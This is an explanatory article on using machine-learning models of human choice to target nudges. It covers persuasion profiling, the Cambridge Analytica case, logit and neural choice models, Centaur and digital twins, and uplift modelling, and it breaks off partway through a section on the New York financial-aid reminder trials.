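# Using machine-learning models of people's choices to change behaviour, and the ethics of tailoring to individual traits

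## Background: nudges, recommendations and differences between people

Organisations such as employers, health services, shops and political campaigns can use machine learning to help change what people do. A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past data. With enough records of past choices, it can predict what a particular person is likely to choose next. An organisation can use that prediction to decide whom to remind, which product to show or how to word a message.

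The practice builds on an older idea, choice architecture, the design of the setting in which people choose, including the order of the options, their wording, and what happens to someone who does nothing. The usual example is a school cafeteria. The food has to be in some order, and that order affects what pupils take, so whoever arranges the food influences their choices, intentionally or not.

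A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts behaviour without removing any option or altering incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. An employer who enrols new staff in the pension scheme but lets anyone leave by ticking a box is nudging them to save. Taxing or banning crisps is not a nudge, because a tax changes the price and a ban removes the option.

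A recommendation is a selection or ranking of items for one person, based on a prediction of what that person will like or choose. For example, a music service may choose the next song based on what a listener has played before. Recommendations are a kind of choice architecture, since people mostly pick from what they see first. A nudge usually starts from a behaviour its designer wants to encourage, whereas a recommendation usually starts from the person's predicted tastes. The distinction is often unclear in practice, since a shop can rank its "recommended" products by profit margin.

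### What an average hides

Suppose a bank sends a savings reminder to 100 customers. Sixty save £10 more that month, ten save the same as before, and thirty save £5 less. The average customer saves £4.50 more, so the bank will probably call the reminder a success, although it backfired for almost a third of them. Trying other versions on everybody may not help. Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019) point out in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture* that a new version can produce the same average by influencing a different group of people.

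Real data show the same pattern. In *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) repeatedly exposed the same participants to several influence strategies, which are general ways of pressing a request, such as citing an expert or mentioning that many others have already agreed. This let them estimate the effect of each strategy on each person. A strategy could have a clearly positive effect on average and still have a negative estimated effect for many participants. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), summarising this work in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, reported that appeals to authority had a negative effect on up to 35% of people. The exact share is uncertain because estimates for single people are noisy. But the differences appeared again in a second study with three sessions a week apart, so passing moods are an unlikely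 explanation.

A nudge can also do harm by changing the behaviour of people it was not meant for. *Nudges that hurt those already hurting* (Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment that tested a spending reminder. The researchers sorted participants into "spendthrifts", who spend more than they would like, "tightwads", who spend less than they would like, and "unconflicted" consumers, who are content with what they spend. According to a University of Wyoming press release, *Research suggests budget reminders cause unexpected consumer behavior* (2017), the researchers reminded participants that the less they spent in the study, the more they would have left for other purchases. The researchers expected the spendthrifts to cut back, but the spendthrifts' spending did not change. The tightwads, who already spent less than they wanted to, spent even less.

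Thunström and colleagues attribute this to the "pain of paying", the discomfort people feel when they spend money. Tightwads feel too much of it and spendthrifts too little, and the reminder seems to have increased it only among the tightwads. The team then tried a nudge meant to encourage spending, but participants also took it as a reminder about money, and again only the tightwads spent less.

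Accounts of this experiment often simplify its result. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, the behavioural economist Stuart Mills wrote that the spendthrifts also spent less, which would mean the reminder worked on average and served only a minority badly. The original result was worse, because the reminder did not help the spendthrifts, the people it was meant for.

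Backfiring is therefore different from harming. In Kaptein and Eckles's experiments, a negative effect meant that a person became less persuaded, which does no harm if the request was a bad one. The tightwads, however, were harmed by doing what the reminder encouraged. A nudge can also harm people without changing their behaviour. Thunström has reported that calorie labels on menus make people with little self-control around food feel worse without changing what they eat. She also cites Anders Anderson and David Robinson's finding that people who wrongly believed themselves financially literate responded most to a nudge to take charge of their retirement savings, and ended up worse off than if they had stayed with the default.

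### Describing how people differ

To treat people differently, an organisation needs a way to describe how they differ. One common choice is the Big Five, the standard description of personality, also called OCEAN after the initials of its traits. The traits are openness (curiosity, a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (orderliness and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low moods). Psychologists arrived at these five by looking for descriptions that go together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing.

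Researchers usually measure the traits with a questionnaire. People read short statements about themselves and mark how far they agree, often from 1 to 5. Each trait has several statements, some worded the opposite way round so that a person who agrees with everything does not score high on every trait. If someone gives 4 to "I am talkative" and 2 to "I am reserved", the second answer is reversed to 6 − 2 = 4, so their average for extraversion on those two items is 4. The result is a position on a scale, not a type, and it means little until it is compared with other people's scores. Questionnaires range from about ten items to more than two hundred, and the short ones are quicker but less precise. All of them depend on people knowing themselves and answering honestly.

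Few people will fill in a long questionnaire for a shop or a campaign. This has led to interest in trait inference, which means estimating traits from data such as likes, purchases or conversations. The accuracy of these estimates varies a good deal.

A trait score is also only indirect evidence of what will persuade someone. Knowing that a customer is extraverted does not settle which reminder will work on her. Kaptein and Eckles found that personality measures such as need for cognition (roughly, how much a person enjoys thinking things through) explained only a small part of the variation in how people responded to influence strategies. Need for cognition is not one of the Big Five, so those traits may still explain more. But the finding suggests recording how people respond, where possible, and not relying on their personality alone.

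### Personalising the outcome or the method

Tailoring means varying an intervention to suit the characteristics of the person who receives it. *Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020) distinguishes "choice personalization", which changes the outcome a person is steered towards, from "delivery personalization", which changes the method of steering.

In one of his examples, John and Susan both want to save for retirement, but a contribution of 6% of pay is too much for John and too little for Susan. Nudging John towards 4% and Susan towards 8% personalises the outcome. Another example personalises the method for two people, Sasha and Rory, who could have the same goal. Sasha puts things off, so a default that takes effect without any action may suit her. Rory cares what others think, so a message about what most people do may suit him better.

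Both kinds of personalisation have been used in practice. Mills describes a text-message service, studied by Lindsay Page and colleagues, that used a database of US student aid applications. It prompted students who had not begun to start, prompted those halfway through to finish, and reminded those who had finished about the follow-up paperwork. Mills classes this as personalising outcomes, though arguably every student had the same goal and only the next step differed. His example of personalising methods is a study by Eyal Pe'er and colleagues, who used a questionnaire on decision-making style to match people with nudges towards stronger passwords, and reported stronger passwords than without the matching.

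Past choices can reveal a good deal about which outcome suits a person, but choosing how to influence them requires knowing how they make decisions, which is harder to find out and more intimate. This knowledge can also be useful for more purposes. A list of someone's favourite songs is of little use for selling insurance, but a record that they defer to experts might help, because, as Kaptein and van Halteren note, a persuasion strategy is not tied to any particular request.

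Personalisation can also mean not nudging someone. Hrnjic and Tomczak's formal model includes "no nudge" among the options for each person, and that was the option the tightwads needed.

### From persuasion profiles to Cambridge Analytica

Around 2010 Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles began to write about persuasion profiling: keeping a record, for each person, of which influence strategies work. A profile can start from a questionnaire or from observed behaviour, as Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues describe in *Personalizing persuasive technologies*. The behavioural version has to cope with having little data on any one person, and it does so by mixing that person's record with everybody else's. Say a strategy has worked *k* times out of *n* on this person and has a success rate of *μ* in general. The estimate for the person is then

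(*k* + *Mμ*) / (*n* + *M*)

where *M* sets how much weight the general rate gets. If appeals to authority succeed 70% of the time overall but have succeeded only 3 times in 10 with one user, and *M* is 10, the estimate for that user is 50%. After 100 attempts with 30 successes it falls to about 34%, because the user's own record now counts for more.

Kaptein and van Halteren tried this on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service, who wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Users got an email reminder after three days without an upload, and another after six. One group received a plain reminder, another the appeal to authority that had scored best in a pretest, a third a random mix of messages, and the last messages chosen according to each user's profile. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

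The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, 28.5%, against 26.3% for the profiled messages, but the overall differences between groups were not statistically significant. The evidence for profiling comes from how the effect changed over time. Reminders became less effective as people received more of them, and in a statistical model this decline was slower for profiled messages than for plain or pretested ones. The profiled messages did not do significantly better than the random mix, so some of the benefit may have come from variety alone. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, an earlier test by Kaptein in online retail, reported higher revenue with profiles than without. Some claims about profiling have gone further than the evidence. In Behavioral Scientist's *Scaling Nudges with Machine Learning*, the head of behavioural design at the bank Capital One called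 persuasion profiles "fixed", although Kaptein and Eckles's second study covered only three sessions, each a week apart.

Personalisation also developed separately in policy writing. In 2012 Sunstein proposed personalised defaults, which would give each person a starting option suited to them instead of giving everyone the same one.

Cambridge Analytica was a consultancy that sold voter profiling to political campaigns. Commissioner Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes how the company got its data. It had learned of research at the University of Cambridge that predicted Big Five scores from the public pages people "liked" on Facebook, and in 2014 it went into business with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there. Survey firms paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and give Kogan's app access to their Facebook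 data. Half of them refused at first. The partners then added a promise that the app would not download names or anything else identifiable, but it collected each user's Facebook ID.

About 250,000 to 270,000 people in the United States took part. Kogan used their answers and likes to train a model, then applied it to their Facebook friends, 50 to 65 million people who had answered no questions. He matched the resulting scores to voter records. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the FTC's complaint, so the FTC treated these facts as undisputed without a trial.

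Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined the company's seized computers and found mostly standard methods from freely available software. The company's models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the regulator thought their accuracy on anyone new was "likely much lower". Some staff doubted the company's public boasts. The ICO suspected that the Facebook-derived data had played a part in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used it. It concluded that the data was not used in the Brexit referendum, because the data Kogan passed on covered American voters.

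The deceptive collection of data is well documented, but there is no comparable documentation of a power to swing voters, and neither regulator set out to measure whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote. The scandal made the wider practice famous. In *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (LSE Business Review, 2019), the researchers Sandra Matz, Ruth Appel and Michal Kosinski call it psychological targeting, which means predicting people's psychological profiles from their digital traces in order to influence them. They had studied it for years before the scandal, but they say people listened only afterwards.

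### The order of the work

Building this kind of intervention starts with a choice model, which predicts the option a person will take in a given situation. The next step is to find out, preferably by experiment, what the intervention changes and for whom, because predicting a choice accurately does not establish that a reminder would alter it. Once researchers can measure the change, an algorithm can search through many versions of the intervention for a better one. Tailoring to personality or demographic traits comes after that, because it has to beat the best single version sent to everyone, which must be found first.

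The design also raises questions about whose interest it serves, whether it manipulates people, whether it is fair to different groups, and whether it is lawful. Some of these questions arise long before the design is finished. For example, Cambridge Analytica deceived people on the consent screen, before Kogan had the data to train his model.

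## Building a model that predicts what people will choose

A choice model needs a record of past choices. For each occasion, the record lists the options on offer, the features of each option (such as its price or its place on the page), what the organisation knew about the person, and what the person chose. The options people turned down matter as much as the one they chose, because a shop that stores only its sales cannot tell whether a customer who bought a blue coat preferred it to the red one or never saw the red one.

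The model learns from these records to estimate the probability that a person will choose each option on a new occasion, for example 70% for standard delivery and 30% for express. A probability is more useful than a single guess because the same person often chooses differently on different days.

A flexible model can reproduce past choices by memorising them, so the builder trains it on part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. This test measures the model's out-of-sample accuracy. Which data to hold back depends on how the model will be used. If it will serve existing customers, the builder can hold back each customer's latest choices. If it will serve new people, the builder has to hold back every choice made by some of the people in the data. If the organisation plans to offer something new, the builder has to hold back every choice made in some of the situations. A model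 can do well on unseen people and badly on unseen situations, and much of the recent dispute about choice models concerns that gap.

The simplest score is the share of choices the model predicted correctly, but it can mislead. If 90% of customers take standard delivery, a model that always predicts standard delivery is right 90% of the time, even though it uses no information about individual customers. Researchers therefore often use the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person took. Lower scores are better. The 70/30 forecast above scores 0.36 if the customer takes standard delivery and 1.20 if she takes express. A model that always gives each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69.

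### The logit model

The usual starting point is the logit model. It gives each option a value, *V*, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. With two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(*V*(A)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))]

Suppose standard delivery is free and takes five days, while express costs £4 and takes one day. The shop's past data give a weight of −0.5 for each pound and −0.3 for each day of waiting. Standard delivery then has a value of −0.3 × 5 = −1.5, and express has −0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = −2.3. The formula gives a 69% probability that a customer chooses standard delivery. If the shop cuts the express price to £2, the value of express rises to −1.3 and that probability falls to 45%.

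A computer estimates the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Anyone can then read them. Here a day's wait counts the same as 60p (0.3 / 0.5), and a manager who knows the customers can judge whether that is plausible.

The formula is also known to go wrong when two options are very similar. Suppose the shop adds a second express courier with the same price and speed as the first. The model now predicts that standard delivery's share will fall from 69% to 53%, although customers have no new reason to pay for speed. In reality, the new courier would take most of its customers from the first one. More elaborate logit models avoid this by grouping similar options, but the builder has to know in advance which options people see as similar.

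### A person who learns from experience

People also change their choices as they find out what they like. Reinforcement-learning models describe this by keeping a running estimate, *Q*, of how good each option is. In Q-learning, a person in situation *s* takes option *a*, receives a reward *r* and ends up in situation *s′*. The estimate changes as follows:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

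The learning rate α sets how strongly the latest experience counts. The term with γ adds the value of the best option, *a′*, available in the next situation. When each choice stands alone, that term drops out, and the estimate moves part of the way towards the latest reward. The softmax rule then turns the estimates into probabilities:

P(*a*) = exp(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the options *b*. With two options this is the logit formula again, with learned values in place of weighted features. A high β describes someone who nearly always takes the better-looking option, and a β of zero describes someone who chooses at random.

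Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, simulated a simple learner of this kind with α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and starting values of 0.5. Suppose this learner chooses between two cafés, and a good coffee counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. After one good coffee at the first café, that café's value rises to 0.75 and the chance of going back is 65%. If the second visit is bad, the value drops to 0.375 and the chance to 42%.

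Two or three numbers can summarise how a person learns. But the builder has to decide what counts as a reward, and the model will miss anything the learning rule leaves out, such as a customer's habit of returning to the same café.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network learns from data how past choices and outcomes predict the next choice, so it does not need a learning rule written in advance. It keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state. After each choice, it updates this state using what the person did and what happened, then uses the new state to calculate the probabilities for the next choice. The network learns both calculations during training, so it can pick up habits, streaks and changes of mind that no one thought to include. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common version designed to keep information over long sequences.

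Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, tested such networks on a task close to nudging. In a phone game, a computer-controlled travel agent showed the player one review of a hotel, and the player decided whether to go. The agents followed different strategies, such as always sending the most flattering review or being honest about bad hotels. The researchers collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people. They trained the models on 210 players who had played with six of the agents, and tested them on the other 35, who had played with six different ones.

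The LSTM predicted 82.6% of these decisions correctly, but many of them were easy to predict. The researchers trained 15 copies of the network from different random starting points and picked out the decisions on which the copies disagreed. Accuracy on those was only 53.7%, little better than tossing a coin. The LSTM did slightly better than a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an LSTM naturally gives more weight to recent events, as people do, whereas a transformer would need more data to learn to do so.

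They then added simulated players to the training data. These players followed simple rules, such as trusting an agent whose recent reviews had been accurate, and got better at the game over time. Accuracy on the hard cases rose to 60.8%, and overall accuracy to 83.6%. Training on simulated players alone gave only 78.6%, so the simulation was a useful supplement to human data but a poor replacement for it. Simulated players that never learned gave no benefit.

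*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training them on data from psychological models of how people update their beliefs. The trained models almost always did better than untrained ones, even with settings outside the training range. However, the tests compared their answers with the beliefs the psychological model would have reached, so they measure how well a language model imitates a psychological theory rather than how well it predicts real people.

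### Putting psychological theory into the network

A theory can also go into the network's formula. The case for doing so comes from a series of contests described in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021). In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, entrants had to predict how often people would prefer one gamble to another, for example £3 for certain or an 80% chance of £4. Eleven numbers described the payoffs and probabilities of each pair. Entrants could train their models on 90 pairs before predicting choices for other pairs.

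In an earlier competition, psychological models tended to beat standard machine learning, and the winner was built from known rules of thumb. Machine learning later overtook it, but only after researchers supplied features drawn from psychological theory. In a later competition with 210 training pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models beat the psychological theories. Starting from good assumptions helps when data are scarce, but a model can learn its own as the data grow.

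Joshua Peterson and colleagues took this much further with a data set of over 10,000 pairs of gambles. Classical economics holds that people weigh the usefulness, or utility, of each outcome by its probability. The chance of choosing a gamble is then proportional to

exp(Σ *pᵢ u*(*xᵢ*))

where *xᵢ* is an outcome, *pᵢ* its probability and *u* its utility. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological alternative, replaces *pᵢ* with π(*pᵢ*), because people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Peterson's team kept these formulas and let a neural network find the best shape for *u* and π. They compared the results with a network that was free to use any formula at all.

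When trained on all the data, the free network predicted choices more accurately than any existing theory. A hybrid that mixed the classic theories did equally well, and reached high accuracy with far less data. Few organisations have 10,000 carefully varied choice problems, so this is a strong practical argument for hybrids.

### Centaur and its critics

The models described so far each predict one kind of choice. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict many kinds with a single model, Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from the text before it.

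The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It predicted better than they did in all but one experiment. However, the comparison put the specialised models at somewhat of a disadvantage. As Namazova and colleagues point out, such models are usually fitted to each person separately, but here they were tested on people whose data hadn't been used to fit them.

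Binz and colleagues also tested the models in new situations. Centaur still did best when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships (0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model). It also did best when a task with two options gained a third (0.42, against 0.98). The specialised model did little better there than guessing equally among the three options, which scores 1.10.

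In all these tests, the model predicts a person's next choice from that person's real choices up to then. Namazova and colleagues ran a harder test, in which Centaur had to complete whole experiments based on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People notice and switch, but in some runs Centaur never switched. Testing only the next choice can hide this failure, because a model that merely repeats the person's last choice will be right on most turns.

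Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and found human-like results, including in a task that measures how people explore when they have more turns left. Namazova and colleagues tested the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of extra turns. Binz's team compared total rewards and a measure of exploration, while Namazova's team tracked the share of good choices from turn to turn. Namazova's result is a concern for an organisation that wants to simulate customers over several weeks, because errors in one simulated week carry over into the next.

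Researchers also dispute what Centaur uses to make its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur got worse but still beat the specialised models on all four. Even when only the list of past choices remained, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the answers.

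Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments, using smaller models they had trained on Centaur's data. Removing the instructions again had little effect, with the models keeping 84% of their advantage over guessing. But when the researchers also blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models did worse than guessing. This largely rebuts the criticism that such models only continue a pattern of answers. The models still make little use of instructions, however, which matters if an organisation wants to know how people will respond to reworded ones.

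In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reported further objections from critics, who noted that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic argument that Centaur models behaviour without modelling thought, since it could fit almost any data with regular patterns. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but an organisation that only needs forecasts can still use the model as long as new situations resemble the old ones.

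A model's size matters mainly for new situations. Oh and Gobet found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on unseen participants. Larger models were clearly better on 18 experiments absent from the training data, but only three of their 14 trained models beat the best language model without such training.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given information about one real person so that it can answer questions as that person would. Companies already sell them as a substitute for surveys. Early results looked strong. In one study, twins built from two-hour interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. In another, twins built from more than 500 survey answers each scored 88% on the same kind of measure.

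Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the survey-based twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and asked the original people the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. A high score on this measure is therefore little evidence that a twin captures anything specific to the person.

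Correlation is a better measure of whether the twins capture differences between people, because it shows whether people who gave higher answers also have twins who gave higher answers. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. The improvement is real but small, given that the twins drew on 500 answers per person. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

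In a well-known experiment on defaults, the twins strongly preferred the default option, but they did not reproduce a default effect in a new setting. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training text included the well-known experiment. A designer who tests a nudge on twins could therefore get results that only repeat published findings.

A model can also get an average right without predicting which people differ from it. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared twins with people in 12 experiments, each with two conditions. In an experiment on framing, where the same facts appear in different words, the wording shifted the twins' answers in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people). Yet within each condition, the correlation between a person's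 answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

Twins can reduce the variance of an estimate from human data by at most the square of this correlation, which at the median is under a tenth of one percent. Twins like these might help someone choose one wording for everybody, though even that is risky, because people and twins moved in opposite directions in an experiment on sunk costs. They are almost no help in deciding who should get which wording. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models and other descriptions of each person on questions about political parties, and found no reliable increase in how much human data the twins could replace.

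Part of the problem may be how companies prepare language models for use as assistants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on choices by 208,021 people. Models predicted human choices worse after the extra training that makes them helpful and accurate, and the decline was larger in newer generations of models. That training cannot be the whole explanation, because adding personal details such as age, education and questionnaire scores barely helped any model, with or without it.

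A record of what a person has done is more promising. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had about 600 people complete various tasks and trained a model to predict each person's choices in one task from their choices in another. For tasks involving risk or delay, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.79 with the person's own record, 0.86 with a stranger's and 0.89 with no record. For tasks about sorting and estimating, the person's own record helped barely more than a stranger's (0.780 against 0.786), and the gains were smaller on tasks missing from the training data. This fits Kaptein and Eckles's finding that personality measures are a weak guide to how people respond to persuasion.

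### Whether language models weigh options as people do

A language model might predict the right choice for the wrong reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models for this with about 140,000 questions, each offering a standard product or a better, more expensive one. Some questions described the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. When people think of a purchase as a treat, their weight on quality in the logit model should rise and their weight on price should fall.

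Every model chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, on average more than twice as often. To see whether the weights had also changed, the researchers varied prices and quality slightly and measured how the choices responded. They could do this for ten of the models, with five kinds of description each. Both weights changed in the human direction in only 26% of these combinations, and in the opposite direction in 12%. In the rest, only one weight changed in the human direction.

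A shop could ask a language model whether customers would buy more premium jam as a treat and get a sensible answer, then ask how they would react to a higher price and get a misleading one. The comparison is weakened because the human pattern comes from a theory and earlier studies, not from people answering the same questions. But it still shows why agreement on choices is not enough when an organisation wants to change a price or a product.

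### Choosing between a small model and a large one

For a single, stable decision with a few known features, such as which delivery option customers will pick, a logit model is a good first model to try. It needs little data, and implausible weights are easy to spot. It can also predict the effect of a price nobody has tried, as long as people keep weighing price the same way.

A large model is more attractive when the situation is hard to reduce to a few numbers, as with the wording of a message, or when the organisation faces many different kinds of choice. It can also use patterns that nobody has named. However, a smaller model is not necessarily easier to understand. Oh and Gobet's smallest networks still have over a hundred million parameters, none of which has a readable meaning.

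Builders can also use a neural network to improve a simple model. Ho and Griffiths describe how Mayank Agrawal and colleagues did this with more than 10 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Agrawal's team looked for cases where the network predicted people's judgements well and the simple model did not, worked out what the simple model was missing, and added it. They repeated this until the simple model predicted about as well as the network.

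Small and large models fail differently in new situations. A small model fails when something outside its formula starts to matter, as with the second courier, and a careful builder can often see this coming. A large model may predict choices well when the story is new or an option is added, then fail on a task that looks no harder. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur kept applying old rules after they had changed, far more than people do. Its earlier scores gave no sign of this problem, so the only safeguard is to collect some real choices in the new situation and test the model on them before relying on it.

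## Why predicting a choice is not the same as changing it

Suppose a choice model has passed such a test, and it gives a student a 20% chance of renewing her financial aid on time. Her college still does not know whether to send her a reminder, because the forecast does not show why she might miss the deadline. She may have forgotten it, in which case a text message could be enough, or she may have decided to leave, in which case a message will probably change nothing. To decide, the college needs to know how much a reminder would raise her chance of renewing.

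### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians describe this problem with two potential outcomes for each person. *Y*(1) is what happens if the person receives the intervention, and *Y*(0) is what happens if they do not. Here an outcome is 1 if the student renews on time and 0 if she does not, and her treatment effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). The college can never calculate this effect, because it observes only *Y*(1) if it sends the reminder and only *Y*(0) if it does not.

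It can, however, estimate an average over similar people. This is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

*X* stands for the characteristics the college knows about, *x* for one combination of them (being part-time and over 25, for example), and E for the average. Marketing researchers call the same quantity uplift, and a model that estimates it an uplift model. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2021) showed that marketers and academic statisticians had been working on this quantity in parallel, with little exchange between them.

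If the college has never sent a reminder, its records contain only *Y*(0). A model trained on them can estimate the baseline outcome, E[*Y*(0) | *X* = *x*], but more records of the same kind will not help estimate the CATE, because none of the students in them received a reminder.

Records in which some people received the intervention can be more misleading, because they appear to show its effect. Suppose advisers send reminders to 100 students they consider well organised, and 80 renew. Of 100 others who get no reminder, 40 renew. If 75 of the organised students would have renewed anyway, the reminder accounts for only 5 of the 40 percentage points between the groups. The other 35 come from how the advisers chose whom to remind, a distortion called confounding.

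A randomised trial removes it by letting chance decide who gets the reminder. Apart from luck, the two groups are then alike, so the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated one. With *T* = 1 for people who got the reminder and *T* = 0 for people who did not,

τ(*x*) = E[*Y* | *T* = 1, *X* = *x*] − E[*Y* | *T* = 0, *X* = *x*]

and the college can observe both averages.

Zhang and colleagues set out three conditions for this formula. Every type of person must have some chance of being in either group (overlap). Treating one person must not affect another (no interference). Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated must be unrelated to their potential outcomes (unconfoundedness). A trial can guarantee overlap and unconfoundedness by design. Interference can still occur. For example, a student might forward the text to a classmate in the control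 group, which would make the reminder look less effective than it is. Outside a trial, an analyst has to assume unconfoundedness, because no test on the data can confirm it.

### Four kinds of person

When the outcome is a simple yes or no, the two potential outcomes can combine in four ways.

| Kind of person | Without the nudge | With the nudge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts anyway | Acts | Acts | 0 |
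| Never acts | Does not act | Does not act | 0 |
| Persuadable | Does not act | Acts | +1 |
| Put off by the nudge | Acts | Does not act | −1 |

Stochastic Solutions' *Uplift Modelling for Retention*, a guide to keeping customers, calls the people a company puts off "sleeping dogs" and those who would stay or leave regardless "immovables". Most customers are immovable. *Uplift Modeling* (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial from the travel site Booking.com, calls people who would buy without any promotion "voluntary buyers".

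The CATE of a group is its share of persuadable people minus its share of people who are put off. Like the average for the bank's savings reminder, it can hide the people who are put off. A gain of 6 points could mean that the nudge persuaded 6% of the group and put nobody off, or that it persuaded 10% and put off 4%. Splitting the group by age or past behaviour may show which kinds of people the nudge puts off.

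The table also shows why a better choice model does not solve the problem. Even a perfect prediction of what people do when left alone would group the persuadable people with those who never act, because neither group acts on its own. It would also group the sleeping dogs with those who act anyway. A phone company that contacts everyone about to leave will therefore reach both the customers it could keep and those it has already lost, and it cannot use the forecast to distinguish them.

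Companies that want to separate them usually start from A/B tests, randomised trials in which some users see a new version of a page or an offer and others see the old one. They already run these tests to measure average effects, and the same data can be used to train an uplift model. Moraes and colleagues list Facebook, Amazon, Uber and Booking.com among the users of such models. The simplest approach is to train one model on the treated people and another on the untreated, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. More specialised methods, such as the causal forest described below, estimate differences in the effect directly.

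### Why the least likely may be the wrong people to nudge

Many organisations nonetheless use predictive targeting, and they usually start with the people least likely to act as desired. One argument for this is that these people have the most room to improve. A student with a 5% chance of renewing could in principle gain 95 percentage points, compared with only 5 for a student with a 95% chance.

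But having room to improve does not make someone responsive. In the logit model from the previous section, what matters is the difference between the values of the two options. This difference equals the log-odds of choosing the first one, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is its probability. Suppose a reminder makes renewing a little less of a chore, and so adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds. A student's new probability is then

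1 / [1 + exp(−ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − 0.5)]

The same push raises a 5% chance to 8%, a 50% chance to 62% and a 95% chance to 97%, gains of about 3, 12 and 2 points. A college with a limited number of reminders would do best to send them to students whose chance is near 50%, because they are undecided enough for a small push to matter.

Real reminders might instead raise some students' log-odds more than others', or lower them. But the calculation shows that even a nudge with the same psychological force for everyone can change some people's behaviour much more than others'.

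### The New York financial-aid trials

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) compares the two ways of targeting, using data from two randomised trials at community colleges. The behavioural design organisation ideas42 and the City University of New York (CUNY) ran the trials with 25,167 students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018. All the students had to renew their application for US federal aid, and none had done so by February. Students in the control group got the college's usual emails. The others also got a series of texts and emails before the priority deadline of 30 June. In these messages, the college pointed out that many people renew within half an hour, gave the location of a help desk, and warned students that their status was still "not renewed".

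On average, the reminders raised the share of students who renewed by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38% to 50%.

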